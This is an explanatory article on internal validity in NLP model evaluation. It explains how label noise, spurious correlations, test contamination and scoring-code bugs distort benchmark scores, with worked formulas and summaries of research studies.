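# Internal validity in evaluating NLP models: telling label noise, spurious correlations and code bugs apart

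## What an internally valid evaluation result is

Natural language processing (NLP) is the part of computer science that deals with human language, in tasks such as translating text, classifying it and answering questions about it. Researchers judge an NLP model mostly by running it on a dataset of items with recorded answers and counting how often the model's answers match them. The answer that the dataset records as correct is called the gold label. A shared dataset, together with its scoring method, is called a benchmark.

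Suppose a model labels 1,000 product reviews, half of them favourable, as "positive" or "negative" and scores 62%, where guessing would score about 50%. This low score has several possible explanations, the most obvious being that the model can't tell praise from complaint.

Some of the gold labels may be wrong, in which case the model loses points for correct answers. This is label noise, whatever the cause. Defensible disagreement over a label is instead called human label variation. For example, a careful reader could give "Fine for the price" either label. The model may also have learned a spurious correlation, a pattern that goes with a label but has no bearing on why the label is right. If most of the favourable reviews it trained on contained exclamation marks, it may rely on them and misclassify favourable reviews that have none. A spurious correlation that a model relies on is called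 a shortcut. Finally, there may be a bug, meaning code that does something other than what was intended or reported. For example, if the model writes "Positive." with a full stop and the scoring program accepts only "positive", a correct answer counts as an error.

A capability failure is a wrong answer that remains once someone has ruled out all of these. Suppose a colleague checks the 380 errors and finds that 200 were caused by the full stop and 40 by faulty gold labels. Correcting them raises the model's score to 86%. That score could still change, because a wrong gold label can also cause a wrong answer to be marked correct, and nobody has yet checked the 620 answers that counted as right.

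A high score can also be invalid. A shortcut that also works on the test items will raise the score, and so will a checker that accepts wrong answers.

### Where each fault gets in

A score is the result of several steps, and each can go wrong in its own way. In *Are We Learning Yet?* (2021), Liao, Taori and colleagues reviewed 107 survey papers from across machine learning and found much the same failures in many fields. Many of the examples below are theirs, and several come from outside NLP.

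The chain starts with the training data, which can contain label noise, spurious correlations and stray copies of test items. The next link is the model code, which trains and runs the model. Liao and colleagues cite a comparison of three published implementations of one algorithm on a simulated running task. The three should have performed about equally, but the best earned an average reward of nearly 2,000 and another earned 500. Undocumented programming details can make that much difference even when nobody has made an outright mistake.

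Wrong labels in the test data distort the measurement but don't affect the model, unlike wrong labels in the training data, which can make the model itself worse. Once the test labels are corrected, the old answers only need to be re-scored, and the model doesn't have to be retrained. A test set can also be too small, in which case which of two models scores higher can depend on luck.

The scoring code then extracts, normalises and grades the answers. Many researchers leave this step to an evaluation harness, a package that prompts models on many benchmarks and runs the scoring code for each. Small choices in this code can matter a great deal. BLEU, a long-standing measure of machine translation, compares the model's wording with that of a reference translation, and the score depends on settings such as how the program splits text into words. Liao and colleagues report that these settings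 can change a score by as much as 1.8 points, while the top two systems on one public ranking were 0.14 points apart.

Reporting comes last, when authors choose what to compare and what to mention. In research on recommender systems, a simple older method beat all the newer ones once someone had tuned it properly. The newer methods' scores were correct, but they had looked like progress because earlier authors had compared them with a poorly tuned baseline.

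### Internal, external and construct validity

The terms "internal validity" and "external validity" come from research on schools. Campbell and Stanley (1963) wrote *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* for people who wanted to know whether a new textbook or teaching method worked but could seldom control everything else in the classroom. An experiment is internally valid if it can show whether the treatment made a difference in that particular experiment. They called this "the basic minimum without which any experiment is uninterpretable". External validity concerns which other populations, settings and measurements the effect would carry over to.

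Campbell and Stanley listed eight threats to internal validity, and a couple have close counterparts in NLP. "Instrumentation" covers changes in a measuring instrument, or in the people doing the scoring, that alter the measurements. An example is a change to the scoring code between two model runs. Another threat is bias in how people were selected for the groups being compared, which resembles collecting the positive examples from one place and the negative ones from another. Campbell and Stanley also warned that improving either internal or external validity often weakens the other. Test sentences that differ by a single word make causes easier to isolate, but few people write such sentences in daily life.

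*Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference* (Shadish, Cook and Campbell, 2002), a later book from the same tradition, distinguishes four types of validity. Statistical conclusion validity concerns whether cause and effect are correlated, and how strongly. Construct validity concerns the inference from the particulars of a study to the general concept they represent. All four definitions apply validity to inferences, so a benchmark isn't valid or invalid in itself. For example, "the model got 62% on this file with this checker" may be sound even when "the model can't recognise praise" is not.

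In NLP, internal validity is the degree to which the stated cause of a result produced it within the study itself. The full-stop bug is a problem of internal validity. External validity is the degree to which the result holds for other data, populations or settings. If the model handles product reviews well but restaurant reviews badly, the problem is one of external validity. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. A "reasoning" test that requires only a good memory for facts has poor construct validity, even if its labels and code are free of errors.

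Shadish and colleagues treat the effect a cause produces as the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the cause. In medicine nobody can observe both, because the same infant cannot be on a special diet and off it at once, so researchers compare similar infants and worry about how similar they are. In NLP, a researcher can run the same model on the same items twice, changing only the labels or the scoring code, and measure the difference. The comparison is less exact for training data, because it takes a second training run, and two training runs can also differ by chance.

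Critics can always think up another explanation for a result. For each one, Shadish and colleagues suggest establishing how it would work in the case at hand, whether it is plausible rather than merely possible, and whether it would push the result in the direction observed. The last check takes little effort and rules out many explanations. For example, test questions in the training data raise a score, so they can't explain the 62%. Nor can an over-strict checker explain a suspicious 98%, since it lowers scores. Shadish and colleagues also accept that threats are usually a matter of degree, and that "ruling out" sounds more final than research usually is.

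Medical researchers use the same terms and require internal validity before they consider external validity. *Internal and external validity* (Patino and Ferreira, 2018) describes a French trial in which patients with severe acute lung failure were less likely to die within 28 days if doctors ventilated them face down rather than on their backs. Doctors elsewhere will want to know whether this result applies to their own patients, who may have milder cases. But if measurement or selection errors produced the difference, external validity is irrelevant because there is no finding to apply.

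### The case for settling internal validity first

Elangovan, He and colleagues (2023) applied that ordering to NLP in *Principles from Clinical Research for NLP Model Generalization*. They criticize researchers' habit of concluding, when a model does well on its official test set and badly on some other text, that the other text was "out-of-distribution", meaning that it came from a different population than the training data.

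This explanation is nearly always available, because almost any text sample can be called out-of-distribution and there is no agreed way to show that it isn't. A distribution records how often each value of a variable occurs. That is clear for heights or incomes, but nobody has settled which variables to count for text, and NLP has no formal definition of what falls inside or outside a distribution. Benchmark makers usually don't define the population their items represent, either. Elangovan and colleagues want anyone who offers this explanation to define the population first. They add that a model should ideally be less confident on unfamiliar text, so the explanation has at least one consequence that can be checked.

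They illustrate the alternative with an invented study of customer emails. Researchers collect 500 emails from organisation A and 500 from organisation B, and want a model to sort them by sentiment. A gives better service, so its customers write happier emails, which also carry a signature marker, "FROM-ORG-A". A deep learning model scores over 90% by relying on this marker, while a simpler model that looks for words like "great" and "mediocre" scores 75%. Unaware of this, the researchers conclude that the deep model is better at customer sentiment analysis, because they have tested their code well and a significance test confirms the difference.

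If nine in ten of A's emails are positive and nine in ten of B's are negative, a program that looks only at the signature scores 90%. Random splitting doesn't prevent this, because the signature appears in both the training and test emails. A significance test doesn't catch it either, because the gap between the two models is real and would probably appear again in another thousand emails from the same two organisations. The researchers are wrong only about what causes the gap. If the deep model then fails on emails from organisation C, calling those emails "out-of-distribution" would be loosely true, but it would lead the researchers to gather more varied emails when they could have deleted the signature line from the ones they had.

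A large part of the argument for looking at internal causes first is that researchers have far more control over them than over the data their model will meet in use. In the version of their paper published in 2024 at NAACL, a major NLP conference, Elangovan and colleagues call internal validity a "mandatory precursor" of every form of generalization. This seems right as a rule about what one may conclude, but it is less convincing as a rule about what to do first, because people often discover internal problems when a model does badly on outside data. In one example from the paper, BERT, a widely used language model, did well on an official test of whether one sentence follows from another but worse on an altered version, and investigators then found that it had been relying on word overlap between the sentences.

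Elangovan and colleagues divide threats to internal validity into data problems, which include label noise, poor annotation and spurious correlations, and other problems, such as bugs in code. Their evidence is a case study on biomedical text, in which they examine spurious correlations and assume that the labels are good. They also propose six checks, including how many noisy labels and spurious correlations the data contain and whether the experiments are reproducible, but admit that several are hard to carry out with current tools. They consider a good test set a more practical safeguard and suggest scoring each item together with a slightly edited copy.

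The paper distinguishes spurious correlations from workable heuristics, and both from real understanding of meaning. A model that takes the word "good" as a sign of a favourable review is using a heuristic. It will make mistakes on "not good" and on sarcasm, but the word is related to why the review is favourable. The signature is a spurious correlation because it has no bearing on why the label is correct. Real understanding would involve grasping what the words mean and how they affect one another. These categories are less distinct than the examples suggest. The simpler email model also relies on heuristics, yet it appears more trustworthy than the other model, so internal validity cannot require full understanding. It seems to require some connection between the features a model uses and the reasons for the label, and how much connection is enough remains a judgement about the task.

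Train-test leakage, another data problem, occurs when test items, or information that reveals their answers, reach the model during training, so that the score partly reflects memorization. Liao and colleagues report an example from image recognition in which 10% of the test images in a popular dataset had duplicates in the training set, and scores fell by as much as 14% in relative terms after researchers removed the duplicates. For large language models, this problem is usually called contamination. These models train on huge amounts of text that developers often don't disclose, so outsiders may have no direct way to find out whether the text included a benchmark.

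### Where other authors draw the line

People use the term "internal validity" to cover different things. Liao and colleagues distinguish a learning problem, which is one dataset with one metric, from a task, which is the general skill that the dataset is supposed to represent. They call a failure internal if it occurs within a single learning problem and external if it occurs between the learning problem and the wider task.

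Liao and colleagues (2021) class shortcuts as a problem of external validity. In one of their examples, a set of chest X-rays for detecting collapsed lungs, most of the positive images showed a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition, and models learned to detect the drain. Under this scheme, the score correctly measures performance on those images, and the error is treating it as a measure of diagnostic skill. Disagreement among annotators is also an external problem. Plain label errors are internal, though Liao and colleagues thought it unclear how much they affect measured performance.

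Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025), in *In Benchmarks We Trust ... Or Not?*, stay closer to the original sense. They treat internal validity as the question of whether the variable of interest or a confound caused the result, and they place three things under it: annotation quality, superficial patterns that a model can exploit, and contamination. They count disagreement among annotators as a cause of poor annotation, so it also falls under internal validity. They have no separate heading for bugs. The closest section covers inconsistent evaluation set-ups, such as differences in prompts, and they place it under statistical validity. They cite a survey of 212 papers in which only 20.7% controlled such differences well enough for a fair comparison.

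| Problem | Elangovan and colleagues | Liao and colleagues | Gevers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong gold labels | internal | internal | internal |
| Annotator disagreement | no separate heading | external | internal |
| Spurious correlations and shortcuts | internal | external | internal |
| Leakage and contamination | internal | internal | internal |
| Faulty code | internal | internal | no heading |
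| Inconsistent evaluation settings | no separate heading | internal | statistical |

The sharpest disagreement is over shortcuts, and it can mostly be resolved by specifying the claim being tested. If a paper claims only that method A outscores method B on a given set of X-rays, the chest drains don't undermine that claim. If it claims that the model detects collapsed lungs, the drains are a rival explanation for the score on that same test set, regardless of how the model would do at another hospital. Liao and colleagues were mainly interested in whether new algorithms beat old ones, and their distinction between internal and external validity suits that purpose. For anyone who wants to know why a model scored as it did, shortcuts are a problem of internal validity.

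Papers on language models for programming use the term "internal validity" loosely. Four from 2026 discuss the risk that a model saw the test tasks, or text much like them, in training. *Cadence* lists this risk under external validity, *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* and *DePro* list it under internal validity, and *Improving Code Generation via Small Language Model-as-a-judge* lists it under construct validity. The reasoning matters more than the heading, and *Improving Code Generation via Small Language Model-as-a-judge* has the best reasoning of the four. It measures how much a model's code improves when a second model helps to pick the answer, and any leaked tasks were present both with and without the second model. Leakage therefore threatens the measured gain less than it threatens the raw scores. It can still affect the gain,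 because the second model can add little when the first has already memorized the answer.

Submission checklists give little help with any of this. In *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) identified 22 recurring concerns in 257 papers and looked for them in the checklists of two major venues, ACL for NLP and NeurIPS for machine learning. The ACL checklist covered eight of the concerns and the NeurIPS checklist covered six. Neither had an item on whether the gold labels are right or whether the data contain patterns that give the answers away.

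## What theory says about noisy labels and spurious features

Label noise is the easiest of these faults to treat mathematically, at least when the errors are random. Suppose a test has multiple-choice questions with K options each. A model's true accuracy, a, is the share of questions it really answers correctly, and the noise rate, r, is the share of gold labels that are wrong. Assume the noise is uniform, meaning that every question is equally likely to have a wrong gold label and every wrong option is equally likely to be recorded as correct.

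### Random errors in the gold labels

A model can earn a point in two ways. It can give the right answer to a question whose gold label is right, which has probability a(1 − r). It can also give a wrong answer that happens to match a wrong gold label. The model is wrong with probability 1 − a, the label is wrong with probability r, and the two coincide with probability 1/(K − 1), because there are K − 1 wrong options. Adding the two gives:

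observed accuracy = a(1 − r) + (1 − a) × r/(K − 1)

With four options and 6.5% of the labels wrong, a model with a true accuracy of 95% scores about 88.9%, and one with a true accuracy of 90% scores about 84.4%. Both lose a lot, but the better model is still ahead. Rearranging the formula shows why:

observed accuracy = r/(K − 1) + a × [1 − rK/(K − 1)]

The first term is the same for every model, so it cancels when we compare two models. The gap between them is multiplied by the factor in square brackets, here 0.913, so a gap of 5 points becomes about 4.6. As long as this factor is positive, the better model scores higher on average.

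The factor stays positive while r is below (K − 1)/K, or 75% for four options. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) gives the same limit for the true answer to remain the most common label. At that limit the labels are random, and every model scores 25%. With two options the factor is 1 − 2r, and anyone who knows r can calculate the true error rate from the observed one. *Classification with imperfect training labels* (2018) gives the true error rate as (observed error rate − r)/(1 − 2r). If 10% of the labels are wrong and a model's observed error rate is 18%, its true error rate is 10%.

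A smaller gap is also harder to distinguish from chance. Chance variation in a score falls with the square root of the number of items, so if the gap is multiplied by 0.913, a test needs about 20% more items to separate two models equally reliably. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) uses this trade-off between gap size and number of items to work out how to spend a labelling budget when comparing two classifiers, programs that sort items into classes. The usual practice is to have several people label each item and take the majority view. Suppose each annotator is right 80% of the time. A majority of three is then right 89.6% of the time, which makes the gap between the classifiers 1.32 times as wide. Collecting one label each for three times as many items takes the same number of labels but reduces chance variation by a factor of 1.73, so it separates the classifiers more reliably.

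Dorner and Hardt proved that, for two-class tasks with a large enough budget, labelling more items once each is better than labelling fewer items several times. Their proof relies on assumptions about how label errors relate to the classifiers' errors, and it leaves the question open for tasks with more than two classes. The advice applies only to ranking models. Someone who wants to measure a model's actual accuracy has good reason to pay for cleaner labels, and someone with few unlabelled items can only label the same ones again.

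If annotators confuse some classes more than others, the ranking of classifiers is less reliable. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, allowed each class its own error rates. They proved that a perfect classifier still gets the highest expected score, 1 minus the noise rate, provided that the right label remains the most common one within every class. The theorem doesn't guarantee that imperfect classifiers are ranked correctly.

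Suppose a test set has 500 favourable and 500 unfavourable reviews, and annotators mislabel a random 40% of the favourable ones but label all the unfavourable ones correctly. A perfect model would score 80%. A model that misclassifies only 100 favourable reviews has a true accuracy of 90% and scores 78%, because 40 of its mistakes match a wrong label. A model that misclassifies only 80 unfavourable reviews has a higher true accuracy, 92%, but scores 72%, because none of its mistakes match a wrong label.

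A model with enough training data can average out random label errors. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a toy task that has eight possible inputs and a one-in-four chance that any label is wrong. A classifier that fits eight training examples perfectly also reproduces their errors, and is right 75% of the time. With 32 examples, the right label outnumbers the wrong one for each input, and the best-fitting classifier makes no mistakes. Averaging works only because the errors have no pattern. If annotators make the same mistake on the same kind of item, a model trained on more data will still learn the mistake.

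### When the errors have a pattern

The claim that uniform noise preserves model rankings assumes that whether a gold label is wrong, and which wrong answer it records, is independent of which questions a model gets wrong and what it answers instead. An invented example shows what can happen when this assumption fails. A test has 1,000 items, of which 50 are mislabelled.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
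| Right answers on the 950 correctly labelled items | 874 | 855 |
| Right answers on the 50 mislabelled items | 46 | 10 |
| Answers that match a wrong label | 2 | 40 |
| True accuracy | 92.0% | 86.5% |
| Accuracy as scored | 87.6% | 89.5% |

Model A is better on both kinds of item, yet B scores almost 2 points higher. Out of 1,000 items, A gains 19 over B on the correctly labelled ones, but B gains 38 over A by agreeing with wrong labels. If the task had four options and the noise were uniform, the formula would predict scores of 87.5% for A and 82.4% for B. The prediction would be nearly right for A but 7 points too low for B.

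Model B could easily arise if the same people labelled both the training and test data. Perhaps they marked every review that mentions a refund as negative, including "My refund came in a day, wonderful service". A model trained on their labels would learn this rule and score higher on the test for following it.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found a model resembling model B among the 114 they ran on seven benchmarks. Several of the benchmarks test whether a model can pick the best of two or more answers, and six of the models were reward models, which score other models' answers. One reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with 78% of the labels that their method had flagged as wrong, compared with 38% for its peers. It was trained on an unusually large collection of public preference data, which may have overlapped with the benchmarks.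 Its developers may also have tuned it too closely to this kind of test. Many of the wrong labels came from mechanical rules, such as one that pairs a short "good" answer with a detailed answer containing a planted flaw. Sometimes the short answer is so thin that the flawed one is better.

Labels produced by a language model pose a similar danger. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas the noise formula assumes one third. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the gold labels, weaker models scored too high because they shared many of the labelling model's mistakes. Stronger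 models scored too low because their correct answers were marked wrong on questions that the labelling model had got wrong.

Dorner and Hardt worked out exactly when label errors reverse a ranking in a two-class task. Only items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the comparison. Suppose only the better model is right on 10% of items and only the worse model is right on another 6%, a true gap of 4 points. If 90% of the labels are right in both groups of items, the expected measured gap is 3.2 points. But if the labels are right on only 70% of the first group and 95% of the second, the worse model is expected to lead by 1.4 points, even though most labels in both groups are right.

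Dorner and Hardt assume that labels are at least as accurate on items that only the better model gets right as on items that only the worse model gets right, because the better model's mistakes tend to fall on hard items, which also confuse annotators. This is plausible when the label errors come from annotators struggling with difficult items. It is less plausible when a labelling rule produced the errors or, as they note, when the worse model has trained on part of the test set.

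Simulating random errors can't settle whether the independence assumption holds, because the simulated errors are independent by design. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a safety benchmark covering many countries, includes 1,000 simulations in which the grader's verdicts were randomly flipped. The models' ranking barely changed, with average rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. Its makers acknowledge that this does not rule out systematic bias. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) examined real labelling errors in image benchmarks and found that some models changed places in the ranking as the share of mislabelled items rose.

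### Should any single word predict the label?

Spurious correlations have proved harder to define precisely than wrong labels. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) proposed the strict criterion that, in a task that requires understanding language, no single word should carry any information about the label. In a two-class task, half the texts containing any given word should be positive and half negative. They call a task that meets this condition a competency problem.

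Gardner and colleagues' main example is the word "amazing" in film reviews. Most reviews that contain it are favourable, so it is reasonable to use the word if the only goal is to sort reviews. But a person who knows English also understands "amazing" in a sarcastic or negated sentence, and judges the review by how its words combine. Gardner and colleagues argue that in a test of this ability, the word alone should not help predict the label. They therefore treat every correlation between a single word and a label as spurious, and call such a correlation in a dataset an artifact.

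Gardner and colleagues explain how artifacts arise by modeling a biased data collector. The collector draws texts from a pool in which no word predicts the label, but rejects each negative text containing "amazing" with probability s and draws again. Suppose 100 positive and 100 negative texts with the word come up, and s is one half. The collector keeps all 100 positive texts and about 50 negative ones, so two thirds of the texts with "amazing" are now positive. In general, the positive share is 1/(2 − s). They argue that the outcome resembles that of many real biases, such as instructions that prompt crowdworkers to use certain phrases, but do not claim that people really collect data this way.

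Collecting more data in the same way doesn't help. The share stays at two thirds whether the dataset has 150 texts with the word or 150,000, and the larger dataset only makes the deviation more certain. This is the basis of their statistical test. For a word that occurs n times and goes with a label in a share p of those cases, they compute

z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

where p₀ is the share expected if the word carried no information. A word seen 400 times in a dataset with three equally common labels, and with one of them 45% of the time, has a z of (0.45 − 0.333)/0.0236, or about 4.95. For a single word that would be overwhelming evidence. But anyone who tests thousands of words will find some large deviations by chance, so the threshold has to be higher.

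Gardner and colleagues applied the test to SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. SNLI has a vocabulary of about 28,000 words, and correcting for that many tests at a 1% significance level sets the threshold at about 4.96, which the word in the example just misses. A word seen 4,000 times would pass with a share of slightly over 37%, while one seen 40 times would need about 70%. The test therefore finds many common words that lean slightly toward one label, which earlier methods missed because they looked mainly at the size of the lean.

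Such words included "for", "to", "there" and "near". Models also learned to associate them with labels. Gardner and colleagues gave a model trained on SNLI single words as input, and its confidence in the associated label was on average 8 to 15 percentage points higher for words with a high z than for words with a low z.

A high z shows that a word and a label are correlated, but the word may still be part of the reason the label is right. Gardner and colleagues also tested a dataset on which word a phrase attaches to, as in "ate spaghetti with forks" and "ate spaghetti with meatballs". They concede in a footnote that some strong correlations in this dataset are not artifacts, because English grammar leaves almost no choice. For instance, a phrase beginning with "of" hardly ever attaches to the verb "have".

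*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) separates two ideas that the criterion treats as one. A word is informative if its presence helps to predict the label. A label is invariant to a word if replacing the word would leave the label unchanged. The paper uses a toy language of restaurant reviews, each with a food, a verb phrase such as "was" or "wasn't", and an adjective. Suppose 80% of the pizza reviews are favourable and 80% of the sushi reviews are unfavourable. "Pizza" is then informative, but changing "the pizza was delicious" to "the sushi was delicious" doesn't change the label. A model that relies on "pizza" has learned a shortcut that will fail wherever people prefer sushi.

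A label can also depend on words that don't predict it individually. Suppose reviewers express praise equally often as "was delicious" and "wasn't disappointing", and criticism equally often as "was disappointing" and "wasn't delicious". Each verb and adjective then appears equally often with both labels, so none is informative on its own, but changing either the verb or the adjective reverses the verdict. A dataset can therefore pass Gardner and colleagues' test even though the label depends on all of these words.

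In the toy language, a word can become informative in three ways: reviewers may favour one food, they may use negation more in one kind of review than in the other, or they may use negation in fewer than half of their sentences. The last is hardly a bias, since people rarely say "wasn't disappointing" as often as "was delicious", so adjectives will predict sentiment in nearly any natural collection of reviews. Eisenstein concluded that informativeness is necessary but not sufficient for a spurious correlation to be harmful, and that finding the harmful ones requires knowledge of the task. For example, a researcher has to know that actors' names should not affect whether a film review is favourable.

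Eisenstein's distinction fits the definition of a spurious correlation used here better than Gardner and colleagues' does. Under it, "pizza" is spurious and "amazing" is not, although relying on "amazing" alone will still cause mistakes, much like the workable heuristics that Elangovan and colleagues describe. The word "not" is harder to classify, because it is a strong clue to contradiction in datasets like SNLI but is also often part of the reason two sentences contradict each other. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that many features in language are mixed in this way, and that neither criterion works for them. A model should use such a word without relying on it alone.

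*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes correlations that exist in the world, such as water behind water birds in photographs, from those caused by distorted sampling. Better sampling can remove only the second kind.

### The limits of balancing

One remedy suggested by Gardner and colleagues' criterion is to balance the dataset by adding or removing items until no single word predicts the label. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) argues that this does too little or too much. It gives a training set of four phrases, in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. The set is balanced because each of the four words appears once with each label. A model can still get every item right by memorizing the pairs, but having learned that "very good" is positive, it will misjudge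 "not very good".

Balancing pairs of words would block this, but a model could then memorize groups of three. If balancing continues up to groups as long as the longest text, every text must appear equally often with every label, and there is nothing left to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky didn't know whether some intermediate level of balancing would remove all the spurious correlations and keep enough of the useful ones.

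They also doubted that such a point would be desirable. When a text leaves things out, people rely on default assumptions, for instance that someone who receives a gift is pleased. These assumptions are sometimes false, so by a strict standard they are spurious, but a reader without them would understand very little. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing removes some spurious correlations and can help models generalize, but they object to treating it as a complete solution.

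Most of this argument concerns training data. Losing useful signal matters less in a test set, because the model doesn't have to learn from it. A researcher who suspects a particular shortcut can build a test set in which that shortcut no longer works and leave everything else unchanged. But the argument about pairs still applies, because a model that does well on a test set balanced for single words may be using unbalanced combinations of words.

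### Why a random split cannot expose a shortcut

Researchers commonly test a model on data it didn't see in training, usually obtained by splitting one dataset at random. This helps detect a model that has merely memorized its training examples, because it will do badly on new ones. But a random split gives the training and test sets the same patterns, including spurious ones, apart from chance differences.

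In the hypothetical study of customer emails, the signature predicted the right sentiment in 90% of emails. In a random test set of 1,000 emails, it will almost always be right for between 870 and 930, so a model that relies on it will score about as well on the test as in training. In a sense the model has learned something general, as the similar scores suggest, because the pattern holds throughout this collection of emails.

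Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) demonstrated the problem in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* with pictures of stars and moons. In their training data, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The stars were also larger. A model could therefore succeed by recognizing shapes, counting white pixels or noting position. All three rules also work on test pictures drawn the same way, so scores on those pictures can't show which rule the model has learned. When the researchers moved the shapes to other corners, a simple network that had done very well fell to chance, because it had learned position.

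A test set can distinguish two rules only if it contains items on which they give different answers. The star and moon data had no such items, and a larger test set drawn in the same way would have had none either. The email data have some, because the signature is misleading in about 100 of the 1,000 test emails. A model that relies on the signature would get nearly all of those wrong, while a model that relies on the message itself would do about as well on them as on the rest. The overall score doesn't show this difference, and a researcher has to suspect the signature to know which 100 emails to check.

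The same thing happens with real data. Elangovan and colleagues built a simple model from crude features of biomedical texts, such as the distance between two protein names. Its agreement with the gold labels, measured by kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.54 on the training set and 0.55 on the test set, so the crude patterns were about equally useful in both. Using a collection of real and fake news, Verma (2026) found in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* that a language model with a near-perfect score on held-out articles did far worse on articles about other topics.

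### One score and several unknowns

Suppose a model scores 84.4% on a four-option test. If all the gold labels are right, its true accuracy is 84.4%. If 6.5% of them are wrong at random, its true accuracy is 90%, and if 10% are wrong, it is about 93.5%. The score alone cannot show which of these is the case, and adding test items would only measure the 84.4% more precisely. Statisticians call a quantity like this true accuracy unidentified, meaning that even unlimited data of the same kind could not determine it.

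Testing more models doesn't solve the problem, because ten models give ten scores but there are eleven unknowns: ten true accuracies and the noise rate r. The scores do put an upper limit on r, because under uniform noise no model can be expected to score above 1 − r. A reliable score of 97% would mean that at most about 3% of the labels are wrong. This limit doesn't hold if the model has learned to reproduce the wrong labels, as model B did.

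Shortcuts add another unknown, which is how much of the score comes from them. A model that classified half the emails correctly from their content and guessed the rest from the signature, which is right 90% of the time, would score 95%. So would a model that ignored signatures and classified 95% of the emails correctly from their content. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) makes a similar point about contamination, that a single benchmark score combines real ability with whatever the model gained from having seen the test material.

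Graders that make mistakes fit the same framework. Many researchers now use a language model, called an LLM judge, to decide whether another model's answer is right. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard equation, which in the notation used here is

observed accuracy = q₁a + (1 − q₀)(1 − a)

where q₁ is the share of right answers that the judge accepts and q₀ is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The formula for uniform label noise is the special case in which q₁ is 1 − r and q₀ is 1 − r/(K − 1). An observed accuracy of 80% could come from a perfect judge and a model that is right 80% of the time. It could also come from a judge that rejects a fifth of all right answers and a model that is always right, or from a judge that accepts half of all wrong answers and a model that is right only 60% of the time.

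*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating both rates separately, on a set of answers that people have graded, and then solving the equation for a. The correction divides by q₀ + q₁ − 1, so it magnifies errors when the judge is weak. If the judge accepts 60% of right answers and rejects 50% of wrong ones, the divisor is 0.1, and a 1-point error in the observed score becomes a 10-point error in the estimate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that using the same correction for several models assumes that the judge errs at the same rates on all of them. Kim and colleagues' results make this doubtful, and they advise measuring the rates for each pair of judge and model.

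*Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of LLM judges that check software agents handling transactions, describes an extreme case. In one batch, the judge reported no failures. There may have been none, or the judge may have missed them all. The paper concludes that without independent human data, a reported failure rate of 0% doesn't limit how high the true rate could be.

Records of which model got which item right contain more information than total scores do. Land and Bikel used them to find wrong labels, treating an item as suspicious if stronger models miss it more often than weaker ones. A panel of strong language models judged 95% of the 200 most suspicious items to be mislabelled. But the same pattern can appear when an item has no single best answer or is too hard for even the best models, so someone still has to read the item. Their statistical model also has an identification problem.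 Making every model more able and every item harder by the same amount leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the data can only determine the models' ability relative to the items' difficulty. Land and Bikel therefore fixed the scale by convention, setting the average ability to zero.

### Why there is no formula for bugs

The formulas above work because label noise has a known form. A label is one of K options, so a table of probabilities can cover all the ways it can be wrong. A spurious correlation also has a known form, a statistical relation between a feature and a label, which is why Gardner and colleagues could write a test for it. A bug can be almost anything, such as code that cuts off long questions, trains a model on shuffled labels or computes the wrong average, so bugs have no common form that a formula could describe.

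A bug's errors are usually not random, either. The same code makes the same mistakes on the same answers every time, so repeating the scoring won't average them out. In principle, the judge equation could cover a bug in the scoring code, with its own values of q₁ and q₀, but those values might apply to only one model. With the full-stop bug, for example, q₁ is 0 for a model that always ends its answer with a full stop and 1 for one that never does. Someone who tested the scoring code only on the model without full stops would find no errors.

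Uniform label noise lowers the score of any model that does better than chance, while a shortcut that works on the test items raises the score. A bug can raise or lower scores, or help one model and harm another, so the direction of its effect is unknown in advance. Shadish and colleagues' check on the direction of an effect can therefore rule out a particular bug, but not bugs in general.

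## Relabelling studies of label errors

In a relabelling study, people check a test's gold labels, because a model's score can't show how many of them are wrong. Researchers first choose which items to check, either at random or by using a program to flag suspicious ones. Several annotators then judge each item independently, ideally without seeing the gold label. If they disagree, an adjudicator picks an answer or records that the item has no single right answer. Finally, the researchers rescore the models with the corrected labels or without the faulty items.

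If a relabelling study changes only the labels, any change in the scores must come from them, so this design is good for measuring how much label errors affect a score. It is less reliable for estimating how common the errors are, because that estimate depends on how the researchers chose the items and whether the new labels are better than the old ones.

### Ten test sets in 2021

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt and colleagues (2021) checked ten widely used test sets, six of images, three of text and one of audio. They used a method called confident learning to find possible label errors. A model predicts the label of each item without having trained on that item, and the method uses these predictions to estimate how often annotators record one class as another. It then flags the items for which the predictions most strongly favour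 a different label.

Five crowdworkers judged each flagged item, except in the two largest datasets, where they judged a random sample of the flagged items. An item counted as mislabelled if fewer than three of the five supported the gold label. On average, 51% of the flagged items met this criterion, which implies that at least 3.3% of all the labels were wrong. The rate ranged from 0.15% for handwritten digits to 10% for quick sketches, and was 2.9% for IMDB film reviews.

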